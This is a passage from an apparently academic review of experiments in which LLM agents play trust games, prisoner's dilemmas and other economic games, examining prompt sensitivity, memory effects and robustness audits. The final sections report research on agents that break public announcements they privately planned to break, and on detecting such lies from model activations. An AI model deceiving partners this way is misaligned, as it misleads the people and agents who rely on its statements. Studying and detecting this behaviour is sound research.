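The sizes of the effects agree much less. Going by the averages, making repayment impossible affects GPT-4's gifts about a quarter as much as people's, while replacing a bet with a person affects them about twice as much, so no single correction would fix both. A researcher could use GPT-4 to learn correctly that repayment matters, but would probably get far too small an estimate of how much giving would fall in a town where strangers can't repay each other.

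The human benchmarks also come from four experiments with different participants and procedures. In the risk experiment and the choice between a person and a bet, the participants were students playing for real money, whereas the agents role-played chefs and paediatricians and had nothing to gain or lose. A closer comparison would require people and agents with similar backgrounds to play all the games under the same instructions.

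Even equal effects in GPT-4 and in humans wouldn't prove that the same process produced them. An agent would reproduce the direction of every main result Xie and colleagues report for GPT-4 if, simply by habit, it was generous to people, avoided bets, refused when the odds were terrible, split money evenly, and gave a little extra when the rules mentioned repayment. It would not need to fear betrayal or work out what the receiver is likely to do.

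## Do the trust findings survive a change of model, wording or persona?

Xie and colleagues based their main conclusion on one version of GPT-4, which played 53 likeable characters under one set of instructions. If a newer model, a plainer character or a reworded prompt greatly changed how much the agents gave, the result would hold only for that combination of model, characters and instructions. Later studies varied all three in trust games and the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents' behaviour often changed a great deal.

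### Selfish and unselfish chatbots

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. In their trust game, both players start with 12 points. The sender can give 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which triple on the way, and the receiver can return any part of what they then hold. Some games lasted one round and others six. In a third version, a die roll could end the game early.

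Each chatbot played without a persona, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. The human results come from an earlier experiment in which 82 women played nearly the same games. Ou and colleagues sorted some of these women into selfish and unselfish groups by how much each had given away in a dictator game.

| Share of points sent in the one-round game | No persona | Selfish | Unselfish |
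|---|---|---|---|
| People | about half | 49% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about half | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | about half | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | about half | 49% | 66% |

Changing the persona altered the amounts sent and returned about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot did, and the type of game mattered even less. The chatbots predictably gave less when told to be selfish, but they seem to have exaggerated the difference. The gap between selfish and unselfish personas was 50 percentage points for ChatGPT-4 and 67 for Claude, compared with about 17 between selfish and unselfish women. Unlike the chatbots, the women had not been told to be selfish or unselfish.

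When GPT-4 played Xie and colleagues' 53 characters, its median gift was 70% of its money, close to what the unselfish ChatGPT-4 sent and well above what ChatGPT-4 sent with no persona. The likeable characters therefore probably raised GPT-4's gifts, although the two studies differ in other ways, such as the amounts a sender could choose.

The chatbots resembled people less as receivers than as senders. Suppose the sender gives 8 points and the receiver then holds 36. At the average rates in the one-round game, a human receiver would return 17%, or about 6 points, and the sender would lose 2. ChatGPT-4 would return 32%, or between 11 and 12 points, and the sender would gain. Claude and Bard also returned more than people in the one-round game, but less in the first round of the six-round game (17% to 21%, against 34% for people).

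A serious weakness of the design is that a chatbot played both sides of each game within a single query, so the sender had no other player to trust. The results may show how a chatbot portrays two people playing, which could differ from how it would treat a real partner. Each query also produced 30 one-round games or five longer ones, so the 600 to 700 one-round games for each chatbot and persona came from only about 20 queries, and games written together probably resemble one another. The human data are limited too, because all the participants were women and some had received testosterone, whose effects the original experiment was studying.

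Ou and colleagues also checked whether players adapted to their partners. Among people, when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender gave about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 without a persona hardly responded, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Bard's receivers returned slightly more after larger gifts in the six-round game, but less in the version with the die. Adding the die gives little reason for such a reversal, so these small responses look more like noise than a strategy. ChatGPT-4 adapted somewhat more consistently when it had a selfish or unselfish persona.

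### How much do models expect receivers to return?

A persona can also describe the partner. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what 20 models expect a receiver to return. They showed a model the results of five trust games and asked it to predict what share the next receiver would give back. A program then used the prediction to generate five new results, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The original results gradually lose influence, so the later predictions reflect what the model expected before seeing any results.

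Expectations differed a lot between models. GPT-4.1's came closest to the human benchmark, in which receivers return 37% on average. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, expected less, so a newer model is not always a closer match to people. Some open models' predictions clustered around two separate values. The benchmark comes from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, so its spread probably reflects differences between study averages, which vary less than individual receivers do.

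The team then gave the sender various identities, such as a doctor, an AI or a famous person. GPT-4.1's average predicted return ranged from 30% to 45% depending on who had sent the money. A sender breaks even at a third, so this range runs from a loss to a gain. Each dollar sent brings back about 89 cents at 30% and about $1.34 at 45%. In a further test with invented senders, describing the sender as warm raised the expected return by 16 percentage points, while describing the sender as competent but not warm raised it by only 2.

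For these predictions, the model was prompted to imagine being a researcher and predict what other people would do, so they aren't direct evidence of how trustworthy the models are. When GPT-4.1 itself played the receiver, a formula based on its own elicited expectations predicted its choices only slightly better than one based on the human benchmark.

### The word "profit-maximising"

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of one model playing both sides by having a model play the sender for ten rounds against a program that always returns 0%, 50% or 100% of what it receives. The prompt opens by describing the model as a helpful, profit-maximising or risk-seeking assistant, and the rules are the same for all three personas.

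A sender with perfect foresight could finish with $100 against the program that returns nothing, $150 against the one that returns half, and $300 against the one that returns everything. The table shows average earnings as a share of these maximums, with two fixed strategies for comparison.

| | Returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit-maximising** | | | |
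| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Helpful** | | | |
| o1-mini | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| **Risk-seeking** | | | |
| o1-mini | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| o3-mini | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **Fixed strategies** | | | |
| Always send nothing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
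| Always send $10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When prompted to act as a profit-maximiser, OpenAI's o1-mini ended with $100, the same as a sender who never sends anything, and missed up to $200 in profit. When prompted to act as a helpful assistant, it earned about $237 from the program that returns everything. Li and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's models showed more sophisticated trust than OpenAI's. That holds for the profit-maximising prompt, but with the helpful prompt, which differs by a single word, o3-mini earned as much as DeepSeek-R1 or more.

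The earnings count against the explanation that a helpful assistant gives more out of kindness to the receiver. They imply that the helpful o1-mini sent an average of only about 40 cents a round to the program that returned nothing, and nearly $7 to the others. It could tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one, but it stopped doing so when the prompt called it profit-maximising.

The word could also have changed what the model believed about the receiver. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that if it was profit-maximising, the receiver presumably was too. That would be a sensible reason for caution, but not for sending nothing in all ten rounds. A sender can test the receiver by sending $1 in the first round. If the receiver returns half every time, a sender who then sends $10 in each of the other nine rounds gains $45.50 in total. The test is therefore worth its cost if the sender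 thinks there is even a 3% chance that the receiver will do this.

Because o1-mini didn't run this test, it later drew a conclusion from having sent nothing and received nothing: "it is clear that transferring funds does not yield any additional benefit". Its earlier one-shot reasoning follows the standard textbook solution, which the word "profit-maximising" most likely triggered as a social script. On the same reading, "risk-seeking" triggered the opposite habit in o3-mini, which sent all its money every round to a program that never returned any.

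The rest of the prompt may have contributed. It describes the receiver as someone "to whom you are randomly matched" and later explains that the receiver stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes concluded that it would face a new person each round, which would make the one-shot answer much more reasonable. But the helpful o1-mini was given the same description and did well. In separate tests, o1-mini's gifts also hardly changed when Li and colleagues omitted the fact that the receiver was the same, the average amount returned or the number of rounds remaining.

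Nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to the word "profit-maximising" or to the goal it describes. A follow-up could tell some agents to "finish with as much money as you can" and call others profit-maximising. If both groups sent nothing, the goal would be the cause, not the word. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may not make the same mistake.

### One persona in three layouts

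Unlike the words "selfish" and "profit-maximising", the layout of a paragraph has no meaning that could reasonably affect a decision. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested whether layout alone could change how much agents cooperate, first in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and later in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026).

Ye and colleagues had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the other player's moves, and stays competitive. They wrote this persona in three layouts, as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. They ran 30 games for each layout, and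 both players in a game used the same model and layout.

With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time. With the bullets, they cooperated 23.0% of the time and earned about half as many points. The size of the drop depended on the model:

| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | Paragraph to bullets | Paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
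| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

These figures come from the fuller study of October 2026. In the first paper, from May, switching from a paragraph to bullets made a difference of 76 points for GPT-5.2 and 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's difference runs from 62 to 88 points, so chance can't explain it.

Comparing the bulleted list with the table gives better evidence for an effect of layout than comparing it with the paragraph. The list and the table have almost identical wording, including the instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", but GPT-5.2 agents cooperated about 97% of the time with the table, and cooperation was 74 points lower with the list. The paragraph mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list makes it a separate instruction, which an agent might reasonably take as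 a stronger push to compete.

The researchers also had single agents play against four simple programs. Against the one that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than those with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so the table agents must have defected every time (5 points a round) and the paragraph agents never did (3 points). Yet the table agents nearly always cooperated with copies of themselves. An experimenter who had tested them only against programs would have expected the copies to defect against each other.

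Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to interaction between agents, which can enlarge or shrink a prompt's effect. That is plausible for the bullet agents, since one early defection can lead the other player to defect in return. It can't fully explain the table agents, because from the first round, before seeing any of the partner's moves, they defected against the program and mostly cooperated with copies. The prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed. In some two-agent games, for instance, the record of past moves refers to the "other agent", while in the single-agent games it refers to the "opponent".

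Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph and reworded the game. When the choices became "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 points. The other models changed less, or too erratically to rule out chance. A rise that large means GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard wording, yet the rate for the same persona in the layout test was 98.2%. Unless the layout test described the game differently, some unreported detail of the set-up changed cooperation by at least 17 points.

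### What sensitivity refutes

People respond to framing too. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's senders trusted far more often when they already had a partner than when they had to choose trust to get one. That doesn't mean people have no tendency to trust. Whether such sensitivity counts against a finding depends on what the finding is supposed to show.

Agents that stand in for people should respond to the same things as people, and by similar amounts. Moral wording might well raise human cooperation, so GPT-5.2's 19-point rise shouldn't count against it until someone runs the same test with people. It's much harder to believe that people would cooperate 74 points less after reading their instructions as a list instead of a table. Experimenters could easily test this by printing the same instructions both ways.

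A claim about a model's own disposition requires behaviour that is stable across prompts, and averaging over several prompts doesn't make it stable. In the layout test, GPT-5.2's cooperation averages about 73% over the three versions, but is far from that figure in each one. "GPT-5.2 is cooperative" is therefore a poor summary, although "GPT-5.2 cooperates under this prompt" may be accurate and useful to a company that plans to use that prompt.

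Layout doesn't affect payoffs, so an agent that works out its best move from the incentives should ignore it. The prisoner's dilemma is a rather harsh test of this. In a ten-round game, both early cooperation and constant defection are defensible, depending on what a player expects from the other, so a small nudge could move a competent player between them. That explanation doesn't apply to the profit-maximising o1-mini, because a small test would have shown it how to earn more.

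Sensitivity also weakens claims about amounts more than claims about direction. A change of persona might lower GPT-4's average gift from $7 to $5, but GPT-4 might still send more when the receiver can repay. Xie and colleagues' comparisons between games could therefore hold even if their averages do not. To find out, someone would have to repeat each pair of games under several prompts. The 60-cent effect of possible repayment is small enough that it could easily disappear.

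### A robustness audit

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers check for such problems before they publish. Their robustness audit has five steps, which could be applied to the trust study as follows:

1. State the claim and what must stay the same for it to hold. For example, GPT-4 sends more when the receiver can repay.
2. List the choices that could affect the result, and decide which of them matter to the claim. The receiver's ability to repay does, and the layout of the persona does not.
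3. Fix the alternative prompts, the models and the number of runs before seeing any results.
4. Report how much the result changes, with the uncertainty.
5. Limit the conclusion to the conditions under which it held.

The audit gives one of four verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents settle into stable cooperation is sensitive to implementation. The amount of checking depends on the claim. A study that only suggests hypotheses needs a few different prompts, runs and models, while a simulation that guides policy needs the most thorough audit. This partly answers the objection that audits cost too much. Another objection is that every scientific method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues reply that this is why other fields have developed routine checks.

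The second step leaves room for abuse. A researcher who finds that a result depends on the wording can decide afterwards that wording was part of the social situation, and call the result limited in scope instead of unreliable. Fixing the list in advance prevents this, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their own case studies are not preregistered audits.

Audits also need repeating, because one audit of one set-up may not be enough to show which choices matter. In the same two papers, the team simulated 100 social-media users and measured how much they interacted with people who shared their opinion. In May, showing each GPT-5.2 agent ten posts instead of five clearly increased this, while making agents active more often had no detectable effect. In October, with the same model and 30 runs per condition, only more frequent activity had a clear effect. The statistical tests had changed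 between the papers, but so had the estimates, with the estimated effect of the extra posts falling from 0.030 to 0.001.

### Human averages from unlike individuals

A stable result can still give a false picture of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people from a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. Each participant had fixed neighbours in a network and chose each round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. A player earned 7 units for each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a neighbour who cooperated, and otherwise nothing. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each.

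The agents received nearly the same instructions as the people. To make the game harder to recognise, the prompt called the choices green and brown, as in the human experiment's instructions. It also told the agents, falsely, that their neighbours were humans, which according to the researchers affected behaviour substantially.

Cooperation on the grid varied widely among nine open models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues kept Meta's Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to the human average. Some of the agreement between Llama 4 and humans on the grid therefore comes from this selection. The uneven network is a fairer test, as are two control versions in which players got new neighbours every round.

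| Network | People: average cooperation (standard deviation) | Llama 4 agents: average cooperation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Uneven | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

The agents' average cooperation rates were within 4 to 9 percentage points of the human ones. In both groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference when neighbours were fixed. Someone who saw only these averages could reasonably conclude that the agents behaved like people.

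The agents were less humanlike in how much they differed from one another, as measured by the standard deviations. On the grid, some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, while the agents all stayed close to their average. The same average can come from 100 players who each cooperate 37% of the time, or from 37 who always cooperate and 63 who never do. Agents with randomly varied temperatures were just as alike, and so were agents based on Qwen3, the second-closest model. Describing agents as students, or as men or women, also changed little. Ou and colleagues found much larger persona effects, probably because a persona such as "selfish" gives an agent a goal, unlike "student".

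As a baseline, the researchers simulated players who each cooperated at random at the average human rate. They then measured how far the distribution of individual cooperation rates in each simulated group was from the human one. On the uneven network, the random players were closer to people (0.074) than the agents were (0.091). Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents lacked human variety. But this distance can never be smaller than the gap between two groups' averages, which here is also 0.091. The agents on the uneven network were about as varied as people but cooperated less. The grid with changing neighbours is better evidence that the agents lacked variety, because their distance there (0.136, against 0.125 for the random players) is much larger than the gap between their average and people's (0.054).

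The strongest evidence of a mismatch between agents and people is in how they respond to their neighbours. For both groups, the researchers calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. For agents on the grid that had just cooperated, this probability typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Those that had just defected responded to more cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Repeating the simulation 20 times gave much the same probabilities.

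Some of the human participants may have been playing at random, so the team replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose by coin toss. On the grid, the error after cooperating fell from about 40 points to 26, but the response after defecting was still in the wrong direction.

Errors like these can cancel out in an average, so a group can cooperate at a human rate even though its members follow rules that people don't. The errors stop cancelling when a researcher changes the situation. A researcher who used these agents to predict how people on the grid who had just defected would react to more cooperative neighbours would get the direction of the effect wrong.

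## How does an agent's trust respond to its partner's record?

In the network experiment with Llama 4, agents cooperated about as often as people but reacted differently to what their neighbours had just done. Such reactions are arguably closer to what people usually mean by trust than the size of a single gift is, because people rely more on someone who has proved dependable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this reliance by how often agents pay to check a teammate's work. Checking costs money and a wrong answer can be fatal, so an agent that skips the check is relying on its teammate to be right.

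### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A, B, C and D, must escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can:

- pass
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently
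- volunteer a password

A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the program eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and the others score zero.

A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script, and Chen chooses in advance the games in which D gives a wrong answer. The other agents can only infer that D made a mistake, either because someone who checked D's puzzle got a different answer or because a volunteer died.

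Some models check strangers far more than others do, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. Both versions reason normally within a game, but only the ordinary one carries a running summary of earlier games into the next. If the model checks less with the summary than without it, Chen counts the difference as trust.

| Checks per game | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
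|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than their memoryless versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of checking hardly changed. The drop for GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain, because Chen marks it as statistically significant in one place but not in another.

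Most of the checks that disappeared were on agents other than D. The memoryless GPT-5.1 checked D only about 0.2 times a game (the number of checks multiplied by the share aimed at D's puzzle), so nearly all of its drop from 2.8 checks to 0.4 was in checks on A, B and C, which are copies of itself. For Opus, D accounts for about 1.0 of the 3.5 checks that disappeared. The drop is better evidence of growing confidence in the team, or in a routine that works, than of trust in D. One Opus agent explained that earlier games "have established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

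### What a failure changes

The effect of D's own record is clearer when D makes mistakes. After one failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. For the two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, it stayed at about a quarter. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro come to trust D in particular less, while Opus and Sonnet come to trust the whole team less.

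The figures for the Claude models don't fit that description well. Sonnet checked no more after one failure than after none, so it shows no sign of suspicion towards anyone. After two failures in a row, both Claude models did single out D:

| Approximate checks per game | Opus: on D | Opus: on others | Sonnet: on D | Sonnet: on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D always right | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
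| D wrong in game 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| D wrong in games 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Sonnet's total is almost the same in all three rows, but its checks on D more than doubled in the last row. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that two failures had no effect on Sonnet's trust.

Chen also found that failures close together had more effect on checking than the same number spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, it received 57% of Sonnet's checks and 53% of Opus's in the games it got right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, it received 24% and 37%, even though the last failure was more recent.

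Counting failures doesn't explain a gap as large as Sonnet's. For a simple learner that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the average estimated probability that D is wrong would be 42% in the first case and 39% in the second. But the agents may not have noticed the same number of failures in both cases. In the first two games they have little reason to trust anyone and check a lot. By game 5 they have seen three good games and check less, so it's more likely that nobody re-solves D's puzzle to check the answer. If a volunteer then dies, the survivors know that some part of the password was wrong, but not which part.

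The timing of the failures could matter as well as their clustering. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D. That average includes the three games before the first failure, but excluding them would probably raise it only to about a third, no higher than when the failures were far apart. The strong effect on Opus may therefore come from failures at the very start.

Most models checked less as D kept answering correctly, but within 11 games their checking didn't fall back to the level for a reliable D. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 still aimed 82% of its checks at D after failures in games 1 and 2, and 92% after failures in games 4 and 5. For Opus, the share was 55% after the early failures and 39% after the later ones. Chen suggests that a good start protects a partner's reputation with some models and makes a later failure worse with others. Each figure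 comes from only ten series of games, so this suggestion is a hypothesis to test on more runs. The comparison with a reliable D uses only five series per model.

### The price of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst under every pattern of failures. In the games with an unreliable D, 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had volunteered.

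Flash scores low partly because every check costs a coin. With a reliable D, its three agents spent about 1.9 coins each, which would have left them with 2.1 if they had all escaped. They averaged 0.86, so failing to escape cost them about another 1.2 coins. Flash may fail to act because it doesn't trust its teammates, as Chen suggests, or because it is bad at deciding when it knows enough. Limiting each Flash agent to one check per game would help distinguish these explanations.

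The payoffs also favor trusting a partner that is sometimes wrong. Suppose an agent has four coins, is sure of the other three answers, and thinks D's answer is wrong with probability q. Volunteering at once brings 4(1 − q) coins on average, while checking D first leaves the agent with three. Checking is better only if q is above 25%, and the risk of elimination during the extra round raises that threshold. If D fails in two games out of 11, it is wrong about 18% of the time, so checking isn't worthwhile. If agents started with 20 coins instead, checking would be worthwhile whenever q exceeded 5%, ignoring the risk from the extra round.

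Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That follows in this experiment, where delay is deadly. Flash's behavior might be better in a system where agents can safely wait and mistakes do serious harm.

### Is less checking the same as trust?

Chen's comparisons rule out several other explanations for the change. A model's general caution can't explain it, because the memoryless version is just as cautious. The price of a check can't explain it either, because it is the same in every condition. The puzzles are new in each game and equally easy throughout, so practice at arithmetic wouldn't make an agent single out D.

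However, removing an agent's memory erases everything it has learned, not only D's record. The agent also forgets that A, B and C answered correctly and that the team usually escapes quickly. A better control would keep the memory but introduce a new D in every game. If agents kept checking the newcomer often but checked their old teammates less, they would be responding to individual records.

The remaining effect could be little more than updating on evidence. Chen accepts this and argues that, operationally, trust means acting on a partner's record. That definition is useful for deciding which models should work together, but it leaves out the risk of betrayal, which is important in the trust game. D gains nothing from a wrong answer, so it can be unreliable but can't betray anyone. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants treated the two risks differently, demanding better odds when the risk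 came from a person than when it came from a bowl of marbles. An experimenter could test whether agents do the same by describing D as a faulty sensor with the same record of errors. If the agents checked the sensor as often as they checked a teammate, "reliance" would be a better word than "trust" for what the game with D measures.

### Why longer memories can destroy cooperation

An agent in the escape game can't make D less reliable by distrusting it. But when two agents adapt to each other, one agent's distrust can make the other less reliable, which then seems to justify the distrust. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma and three games with a similar conflict of incentives. They tested seven open models in games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They instructed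 the agents to maximise their long-run payoff and told them there was a 99% chance of another round.

In ten of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at about 95% or higher whenever agents could see a few past rounds. Liu and colleagues call the other 18 "cursed". In 15 of those, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the visible record grew from two rounds to 80. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds visible and 21% with 80. The label also covers some nearly flat results, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in one game.

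Chen's study and the escape game conflict less than they seem to. Chen compares some memory with none, and the two studies mostly agree on that comparison. With no record, cooperation was below half in 24 of the 28 combinations. Chen never varied the length of the memory, and the longest possible record covered only about ten games.

The content of the record matters more than its length. In a further test, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. They call the game a trust game, although it has no sender or receiver and both players choose at the same time.

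| Cooperation | Two real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then two real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |

All five models cooperated more with a long, friendly record than with a short one. A long memory therefore seems to strengthen whatever pattern it contains. That pattern is mostly good in the escape game, where the script makes D right in at least eight of 11 games, but it often turns bad in the games between adapting agents.

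Part of the reason is that a longer record is more likely to contain an accidental defection. If each of two players defects by accident in 2% of rounds, a two-round record contains a defection about 8% of the time, and an 80-round record about 96% of the time. An agent that holds any visible defection against its partner will therefore have reason to retaliate in almost every long record, and its retaliation then becomes part of the record that both players see. D, by contrast, never retaliates, and an agent that checks D's answer does D no harm.

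Games between a long-memory agent and a short-memory one fit this account. When a Gemma agent that saw 80 rounds played one that saw two, the long-memory agent cooperated 18% of the time and the short-memory agent 38%. Two short-memory agents playing each other cooperated 51% of the time, so the long-memory agent's distrust probably affected its partner too.

The incentives also differ. Everyone in the escape game wants the right password, but an agent in a prisoner's dilemma may defect because it trusts its partner to cooperate, so a fall in cooperation does not always mean a fall in trust.

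Liu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in cooperation to reasoning that focuses on past rounds. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first and 100% of the time when it didn't. But for each model, they highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. In the public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma, which cooperated 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

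Training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game raised its cooperation rate with an 80-round record to at least 96% in all four games. Since 98% of these examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of the record. Playing it against a partner that always defects would show whether it still takes the record into account.

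### When agents can make promises

Records are harder to interpret when they contain words as well as actions. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five agents over ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its move, and then chose its action after hearing the others' announcements. It then rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and the program included these ratings in the agent's next planning prompt. Each combination of game and group ran 20 times.

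One of the six games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's own share of the bill, so it pays whatever the others order. If all five order it, however, each ends up with $2 instead of $3. These are the results for groups of identical agents:

| Diner's dilemma | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Average trust rating |
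|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | $2.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | $2.00 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | $2.99 | 1.1 |

The Llama agents cooperated, yet they rated one another lowest. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. All the Opus agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Their orders hardly changed, but they became more honest about choosing the expensive dish. The ratings mainly reflect whether agents do what they said they would. The scale encourages this, since it defines 5 as reliably following through and uses 1 for both defecting and lying.

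Honesty also depended on the game. In the weakest link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. A player who expects the others to choose 5 does best by also choosing 5, and so gains nothing by lying. Opus kept to all 1,000 of its announcements in this game, but broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to give up a dollar for the group to avoid a loss.

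Shi and colleagues report that when agents broke their announcements, most of the time they had already planned to in private. In the diner's dilemma, this was true of nearly all the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke. The planning prompt may have contributed, because it asked what the agent would do and then, separately, what it would say. But in the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned lies, so the prompt didn't always lead to them.

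Mixing models created large differences in payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Opus agents earned an average of $0.02, while the others earned $2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 and the others earned $2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that are free to send.

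The payoffs are evidence against this explanation. If the other four always order the expensive dish, a lone diner gets −$1.80 from the cheap one and $2 from the expensive one. Llama's averages then imply that it ordered the cheap dish about 52% of the time among Opus agents and 31% among GPT agents, and the other agents' payoffs match these rates. But the GPT agents announced the cheap dish far more often (about 79% of the time, against 14% for Opus). An agent that believed the announcements and went along with them should have ordered the cheap dish more often among the GPT agents. Llama may just be more inclined than the other two models to order the cheap dish.

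### Promises after a mistake

Talk can also help agents recover from accidents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents based on Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which the program reversed 10% of their moves, so an agent couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. In half the games, agents could send a one-sentence message after choosing a move, and the partner read it before the next round. Agents could use the message to explain their last move or make a promise about the next one.

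Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, and each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. After both players had defected, neutral agents went back to cooperating 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents' rate is weak evidence of Gemma's own honesty or dishonesty, because their persona allowed them to mislead their opponents.

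Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for advance signs of the deceptive agents' lies. The wording of the agents' private reasoning did not help predict them, but a classifier applied to the network's internal activity separated the promises an agent intended to break from those it intended to keep. Because the classifier used activity from just as the model was naming its move, it may have detected the coming move rather than an intention to deceive. The comparison also included only 25 promises that the agent meant to keep.

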